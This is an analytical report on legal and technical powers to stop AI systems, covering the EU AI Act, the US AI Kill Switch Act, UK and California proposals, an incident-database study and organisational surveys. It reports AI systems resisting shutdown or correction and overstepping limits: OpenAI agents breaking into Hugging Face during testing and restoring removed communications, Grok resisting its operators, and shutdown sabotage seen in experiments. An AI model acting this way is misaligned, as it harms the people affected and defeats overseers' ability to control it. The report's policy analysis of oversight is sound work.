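| Article 14(4)(e) | Provider | Build in a stop that leads to a safe state | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend use and report the risk | The same two dates |
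| Article 79 | National authority | Order correction, withdrawal or recall of a system that breaks the rules | Since 2 August 2026, for rules already in force |
| Article 82 | National authority | Order measures against a compliant high-risk system | In practice, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Article 93 | European Commission | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Since 2 August 2026 |

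Public authorities therefore hold most of the powers available now. A national authority can already use Article 79 against a practice that the Act bans, such as social scoring. But a bank or hospital that sees its AI system going wrong does not yet have a duty under the Act to suspend it. Even when the high-risk rules start to apply on the new dates, they will generally not cover systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly.

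### A recruitment system that passed its assessment

Suppose a provider releases a system in 2028 that reads job applications and draws up shortlists. The provider carries out the assessment itself, as the Act allows for recruitment systems, and finds no difference in how the system treats older and younger applicants. A retailer then uses the system for 1,400 applications. The system shortlists 300 of the 1,000 applicants under 50 (30%) and 60 of the 400 who are 50 or older (15%). At the younger group's rate, it would have shortlisted 120 older applicants.

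A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications. The retailer still has reason to consider that people's rights are at risk. It has to suspend the system, tell the provider and the authority, and have its recruiters read the applications instead. Suspension does not help the 340 older applicants whom the system has already left off the list. The retailer would need to review those decisions separately, which Article 26(5) does not require.

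The authority then investigates. If it finds that the provider broke the rules by using unsuitable data, Article 79 applies. But suppose the data were sound and the records complete. The system gives credit for recent training certificates, which made no difference in the provider's tests on office jobs, but older applicants for the retailer's warehouse jobs have fewer certificates. The system complies with the Act but still puts older applicants at a disadvantage, so the authority uses Article 82.

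It could require the provider to stop scoring certificates, or to stop offering the system for warehouse jobs until the provider has tested it on those jobs. The second measure is a localisation control, since other employers could keep using the system for office jobs. The provider would have to change every copy it had supplied in the EU, including those used by employers that had noticed no problem.

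The retailer's own suspension matters because the official procedure takes time. If the retailer handled 1,400 applications a month and kept the system running, another 60 or so older applicants would miss the shortlist each month while the authority investigated. Before December 2027, a case like this would fall under older law. The EU already bans age discrimination in hiring, and a data-protection authority can order a company to stop processing applicants' data, as the Garante did with ChatGPT users' data.

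### Which developers the American bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to far fewer companies. It would cover an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. A company that had built an equally powerful model but had not yet sold access to it would not be covered.

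The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. The secretary would also require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop the model producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use (a localisation control), and shut the system down completely.

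The bill also lists gentler measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or earlier version. The secretary must consider requiring these measures, along with the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but could decide against them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* overstates this by describing the ability to reduce computing power and disable single capabilities as a requirement.

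According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the government could order a shutdown of models it "deems too dangerous". The text requires more than that. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
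- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad, because agents fairly often do something slightly different from what their operators wanted. A coding agent that changed a safety setting without permission would qualify even if it harmed nobody.

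The bill may also be too narrow, because it excludes events during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not cover the attack. The department could answer that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. Congress could settle the point by adding that an event no longer counts as testing once it affects somebody else's systems.

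The directive against Fable 5 would not have qualified under the bill either, because officials feared what users might do with the model and no covered incident was publicly known. The sponsors still mentioned the events of 12 June when they presented the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The government would keep its export-control powers, so the bill would give it a second way to force a shutdown.

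### After the order

An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out itself, without giving the department direct access to its servers. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records as soon as practicable, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data, and report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order.

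A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force throughout, so the company could wait a week for a first answer with its model switched off. It can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order, no conditions for reinstatement and no duty on the secretary to review the order later. Anthropic negotiated its way back in 19 days, but under this bill a company could repair the fault and still have no defined way to get the order lifted.

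Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules. The higher fine would be ruinous for a company that only just met the revenue threshold, which would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model. For a developer with $50 billion a year in revenue, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, so defying the order might be profitable. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to take a developer that defied an order to court.

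Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed during an emergency might therefore escape a penalty by repairing it afterwards. The bill also doesn't require regular tests that would reveal the defect beforehand.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. By 5 October at least ten more members had joined them, including Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, and the tracker PolicyRisk (2026) showed no roll-call vote. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

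Two related American bills are called the AI Emergency Button Act. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that an attempt to speed one through the Senate failed on 16 September. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the other in the House on 24 September, saying that humans must remain in control of complex AI. A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents. One of its backers, Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can verify who built the agents now running in American networks, a difficulty Hugging Face faced in July.

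### Britain and California

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could, through regulations, give a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives the amendment's text as it stood on 3 June, when it had supporters from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru.

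Sobel's text is better than the American bill on what happens before and after the stop. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel for receiving orders and hold regular emergency exercises. They could not resume work until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials had stepped in to enforce the rules, the High Court could cancel the measures or order compensation.

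In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel said the power would cover both AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. The text may not cover the second, because it applies to systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and a developer might keep a superintelligent model to itself.

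In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC.

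On 19 October the government put forward its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed rules will follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world. The government has thus chosen to improve detection first. An inspector who found a dangerous fault would still need another power, or the company's agreement, to have the system switched off.

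In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he signed an executive order asking experts to study the idea and make recommendations by 16 November. They were to consider whether such a control was technically feasible and would work, and whether independent organisations should keep verifying it, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order does not require any company to install a kill switch, as CBS News reports in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

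Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified plans for containing a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain its system, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days allowed now and in the federal bill.

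These remain recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes the state's governor in January, would decide whether to sign them. The independent verifiers will also take time to set up, since the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria they must meet.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | When | Test of the control beforehand | Latest status |
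|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US homeland security secretary | After a covered incident | None required | Introduced 23 July; no vote by early October |
| Sobel's amendment | UK minister | When an AI-related network compromise creates a catastrophic risk | Regular exercises | Government rejected a kill switch in September |
| California's recommendations | State officials | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | Developers must demonstrate it | Published 18 November; not yet law |

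### Whether the power would help, and who might misuse it

In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, supporters of the federal bill argue that no American law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful AI systems can shut them down when they malfunction. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

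An emergency order is most useful against a company that knows about the danger and refuses to stop. A company may wait too long because a shutdown would lose it business, while much of the harm falls on other people. An order would have helped much less in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, and by then OpenAI had begun stopping them. Computer Weekly quotes a commentator, Marlin, who calls detection "the real bottleneck". The duty to maintain a working shutdown control would have helped more that month than the government's power to order a company to use it.

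The main fear is that officials would abuse the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a government kill switch for any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused. He believes it could threaten free speech. Congress considered a similar emergency power over the internet in 2010 and abandoned it partly for this reason.

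The bill's safeguards include a duty to act proportionately, a report to Congress and the right to go to court. The order against Fable 5 also weakens the objection, because it showed that the government could already take a model off the market with fewer formal checks than the bill provides. But the fourth trigger is broad enough to leave officials wide discretion, and an order with no end date gives a company a strong reason to grant whatever else officials ask for. An order that lapsed after, say, 14 days unless the secretary justified a renewal would limit this pressure without weakening the emergency stop.

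Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies who would trigger a shutdown and most of what would be shut off, but it is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified.

Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident, but the dates don't quite support this. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. The incident may still explain the attention the bill received.

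### Dependent services and false confidence

A shutdown would also harm people who had done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses could lose essential workflows overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs another security company, expects smaller firms to suffer most because many of them depend on the same few models. He advises companies to list the processes that rely on each model and prepare a fallback for the important ones.

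The bill partly accounts for this by requiring the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and allowing the secretary to make companies move dependent services to a backup. Moving them may be difficult. If one developer handles 40% of all requests, and the developers handling the other 60% could each take on a fifth more, they could absorb only 12 of the 40 percentage points. The remaining 70% of the displaced requests would go unserved. Officials would have to decide in advance whether hospitals or power companies should come first, but the bill does not require them to.

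Thierer also worries that companies would do what the law demands and then stop competing to be safer, which he calls a "false baseline of safety". Guccione sees the baseline as an advantage, because customers could rely on controls they can verify instead of a supplier's assurances. Who is right depends on whether anybody tests the controls. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% it had predicted.

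On this point the British and Californian texts are stronger than the federal bill, whose detailed shutdown standards would be voluntary. Independent testing also requires evaluators who are independent of AI companies. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they can keep working with them. California's experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies itself.

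Marlin warns that criminals could try to steal control of a kill switch, forge an order or hold the switch for ransom. Sobel's secure channel addresses part of this risk. The American bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine, and a company facing fines of $20 million a day would have little time to do so.

### Models beyond the order's reach

The British government's objection about systems held elsewhere is correct but limited. Marlin also points out that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no American order can reach. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that officials would first have to find every copy on phones, laptops and private networks. Thierer adds that American rules don't bind Chinese developers, who could gain an advantage.

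A power that covers only some models can still be worth having. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the accounts that the group GTG-1002 used, depended on computers that an American company controlled or rented. An order to that company could have stopped them once somebody had identified the company. On competitiveness, Moran says AI will keep advancing "and it should". A supporter quoted in the sponsors' press release goes further, arguing that developers who can stop their agents will be able to release them sooner and sell them for riskier work. This is only a prediction, though a plausible one for customers such as banks, which need assurances before they buy.

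The bill requires a covered company to be able to stop its technology from producing output, but it is unclear whether this includes copies that other people have downloaded. If it does, no developer could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model. If the requirement applies only to the company's own service, downloaded copies are exempt in practice. The secretary would have to consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions, so the secretary's department might decide the future of open-weight models in a rule about shutdowns.

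Some British critics worry more that other countries could cut off AI systems Britain relies on. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords proposal but said it "only solves half the problem", in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. He wants public bodies to buy British technology first, which would benefit Civo, but the dependence he describes is real. Sobel's amendment would let a minister switch off an American model in a British data centre, but it would not keep that model running for a British hospital if the US government ordered its developer to withdraw it.

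## How often harmful AI systems are stopped: evidence from 1,213 incidents

Most legal powers to stop AI systems are new or still proposals, so they have little record of use. For a longer record, Perez analysed incidents in the AI Incident Database, the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. In four out of five of these incidents, nothing stopped the system.

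### How the study classified an incident

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, dating from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions and gave the other 1,400 to two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. For each incident the models read a summary and up to eight reports, without seeing each other's answers. They had to answer three questions:

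- Was the AI system central to the harm? Perez dropped 187 incidents in which it was not, which left 1,213.
- What, if anything, stopped the system?
- If nothing did, was a stop available but unused, possible but missing, or impossible even in principle?

Where a stop was possible but missing, Perez also recorded whether the gap was in technology or in the legal or institutional authority to use existing technology.

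He fixed the questions and definitions before the models started. He also deposited his rules for settling disagreements in a public registry before applying them to the full set, but he had already seen how the models' answers differed on 200 incidents. To settle a disagreement, he used his own judgement first, then six fixed rules. If neither settled it, he chose the answer less favourable to his thesis, for example that a stop had occurred.

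In 2016, for example, a security robot patrolling a shopping mall in Silicon Valley hit a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruises, then resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the study does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. The missing element was technical, since the robot would have needed better real-time hazard detection.

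COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, illustrates a legal gap. American courts used its scores for years in bail and sentencing decisions, although critics had documented errors and racial bias. Courts could have stopped using the scores without any new technology, but nobody had set up an institution to review or suspend the program, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue.

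A "legal gap" means that nobody had clear authority to make the people using a system, such as the courts that used COMPAS, give it up. Those people were not forbidden to stop using it themselves. A judge, for example, could presumably have ignored a COMPAS score.

### What stopped the systems

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A decision by a private organisation, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
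| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Organisations brought about 209 of the 241 stops. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it produced racist messages, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Automatic cutoffs, which many people picture as a "kill switch", were the rarest kind of stop.

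In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a means of stopping the system could have existed but was not in place. The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of these and technical in 126. Perez classified none of the incidents as impossible to stop.

The definition of a stop is not entirely consistent. Perez counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not the mall's withdrawal of its robots, which also came after the harm was complete. If the study had counted more of these later withdrawals as stops, its 80% figure would be lower.

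### The reversal for physical harm and agents

The overall split between legal and technical gaps hides a large difference between kinds of incident.

| Incidents with a possible but missing stop | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm, such as fabricated videos | 236 | 50 | 83% |
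| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The table divides the same 632 incidents twice, by harm and by autonomy. The reversal makes sense because a bank can stop using a biased credit model with equipment it already has, whereas a car approaching a lorry its cameras have missed needs something that detects the danger within seconds.

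This is still limited evidence about software agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face, because Perez's definition of an agent includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 technical gaps among agents, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The physical harms are also mixed, since 18 of the 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez did not preregister this breakdown and presents it as exploratory.

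The system was stopped in 32% of the 120 incidents involving agents, compared with 18% of those involving the least autonomous systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Permits may also contribute, since an agency can suspend a robotaxi company's permit but has no equivalent power over the maker of a deepfake.

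Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither closely resembles the shutdown sabotage seen in experiments. The data end before OpenAI's agents restored communications that staff had removed, so they provide little evidence of how often current agents resist.

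### Agreement between the two models

The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents. This is less impressive than it sounds, because "nothing" was usually the right answer. Two coders guessing in the same proportions as the models would have agreed about 63% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

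Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.63) ÷ 0.37, or about 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Perez points out that kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. But kappa was 0.77 in his last pilot, which used a fresh sample, so his definitions worked less well on the full set.

The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Much of the disagreement involved operators that could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to do so, because a coder could classify such a stop as either available or missing. The models disagreed about this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, so the division of those incidents into 340 and 632 is much less certain than the total.

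Agreement between the models does not guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed his coding of five. He had deliberately chosen hard cases, so the error rate elsewhere is probably lower. The main result also holds in the 677 incidents that needed no adjudication because both models coded them identically. Of these, 82.6% had no stop.

### Deepfakes and the legal share

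The finding that legal gaps outnumber technical ones depends heavily on Perez's instruction to the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasoned that the main problem for victims was that nobody had a duty to remove the material and no remedy worked across borders. But he also accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content before publication, which is a technical limitation.

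Both models cited this instruction in 249 of the 506 legal-gap cases. Leaving those cases out reduces the legal share from 80% to 67%. Counting them all as technical reduces it to 41%, so legal gaps are no longer the majority. Perez's own test reverses only the 78 cases in which a version of the instruction had settled a disagreement, and the legal share stays at 68% or above.

The broad claim that AI mostly lacks a law rather than a way to switch it off therefore results partly from how Perez classified deepfakes. His finding about agents is less affected, because few of the agents produced content for platforms, but it rests on only 35 cases.

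### Why a list of harms cannot give a success rate

The database contains events that went wrong and that somebody reported. If an engineer stops a faulty system before it hurts anyone, there is usually nothing to report. The database includes some near harms but does not label them, so nobody can say how many successful early stops it contains.

Suppose that 1,000 AI systems develop dangerous faults. Operators stop 900 of them before they cause harm, and somebody stops 20 of the 100 that do cause harm. A catalogue of harms would show a stop in 20% of cases, although 92% of the faulty systems had been stopped. If only 150 systems had developed faults and operators had stopped 50 in time, the catalogue would look the same, but the true rate would be 47%.

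Perez's 80% therefore covers only reported harms, and does not measure how often stopping fails in general or whether operators are getting better at it. People also report visible harms, such as deepfakes, more than less visible ones, which affects the mix of legal and technical gaps in the data.

### Seven binding rules among forty instruments

Perez also examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping it possible. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's law on AI.

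Three of the seven laws deal with AI systems in operation: the EU's, Vietnam's and the older of the two Korean laws. Under the Korean law, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so a company that receives a request could have no way to carry it out. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and also lets the authorities order a suspension.

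The other four mostly restrict a service or its use. For instance, China's 2026 rules for chatbots that imitate people require providers that discover a major security threat to take measures such as limiting functions or stopping the service.

The figure of seven in forty slightly understates how often AI laws cover stopping a system, because 13 of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those 13 as one would make it seven in 28. Perez also leaves out laws whose main subject is not AI. Authorities used such laws against Claude Fable 5, ChatGPT and Cruise, so governments have legal powers beyond the few stopping provisions the survey found in AI laws.

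### What developers promise

Perez concludes that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. These frameworks are company policies for managing severe risks. He examined three of these frameworks and a more general Microsoft standard, but not the framework that xAI (2026), the developer of Grok, put into effect on 30 June.

| Framework | What it provides | Does it cover a running system? |
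|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delaying development and deployment in some competitive situations | No |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halting further development at a "Critical" capability level until it has specified safeguards | No |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Explaining how to interrupt a system; discontinuing one that proves unfit, as one of three options | Yes, but without a duty to build in a stop |
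| xAI, June 2026 | Revoking user accounts; temporarily shutting down a whole system | Yes, but at xAI's discretion |

xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk, until the company has a more targeted response. This contradicts Perez's general statement, although his reading of the three frameworks stands. The word "may" leaves the decision with xAI, and the framework sets no deadline for making it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes substantial differences between some developers' policies, which is another reason not to generalise from three.

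The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further than most of these documents. Its signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are unacceptable, though they make that judgement themselves.

*Deployment corrections* (2023) recommended that leading developers build the capacity to restrict models after release, for example by blocking particular users, because pre-release checks would miss some dangers. The proposal excluded openly published models on the grounds that most such restrictions would be unenforceable for them.

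Companies do halt running models even when no clause requires them to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI was also revising its framework in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

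OpenAI has since described Control Room, a shutdown system for its research work, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The system stops a model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to write a separate shutdown procedure for each project. Control Room is close to the deactivation control that Perez found missing, though the 35-second figure covers research work, not the services OpenAI's customers use.

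At that speed, the stop is a small part of the total delay. When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A 35-second stop would add about 3% to those 18 minutes, and the reviewer could easily take longer than 35 seconds to decide.

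### Asking organisations whether they could stop

Surveys can include organisations that have never had a reported incident, which an incident database cannot. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people. Its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Among 681 European respondents, 59% did not know and 21% said half an hour or less, according to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026).

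An auditor may not know the answer even if an engineer at the same organisation does. The 56% figure therefore measures what staff know, which matters in an emergency, but not how many organisations lack a working control.

Other surveys measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable. The Kiteworks survey measured whether respondents had a tested way to shut down an active AI agent. The Daily Star's *Most companies can't control their own AI, survey finds* describes a poll in which 5% of 235 security leaders in the United States and Britain felt confident that they could contain a compromised AI system. That poll measured confidence in containing a system, not the ability to shut one down.

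American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates a survey result. The information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American bankers which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Of these, 34% chose kill-switch procedures and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline adds the two figures together and treats a bank's weakest area as something it lacks. A bank with a mediocre kill switch and good controls elsewhere would give the same answer as a bank with no kill switch.

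In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents say their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. The true share may be higher, since 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*. But 32% were confident of stopping a system within an hour. Even if that group includes everyone who reported regular tests, at least 20% of all respondents were confident without knowing of a documented, regularly tested process.
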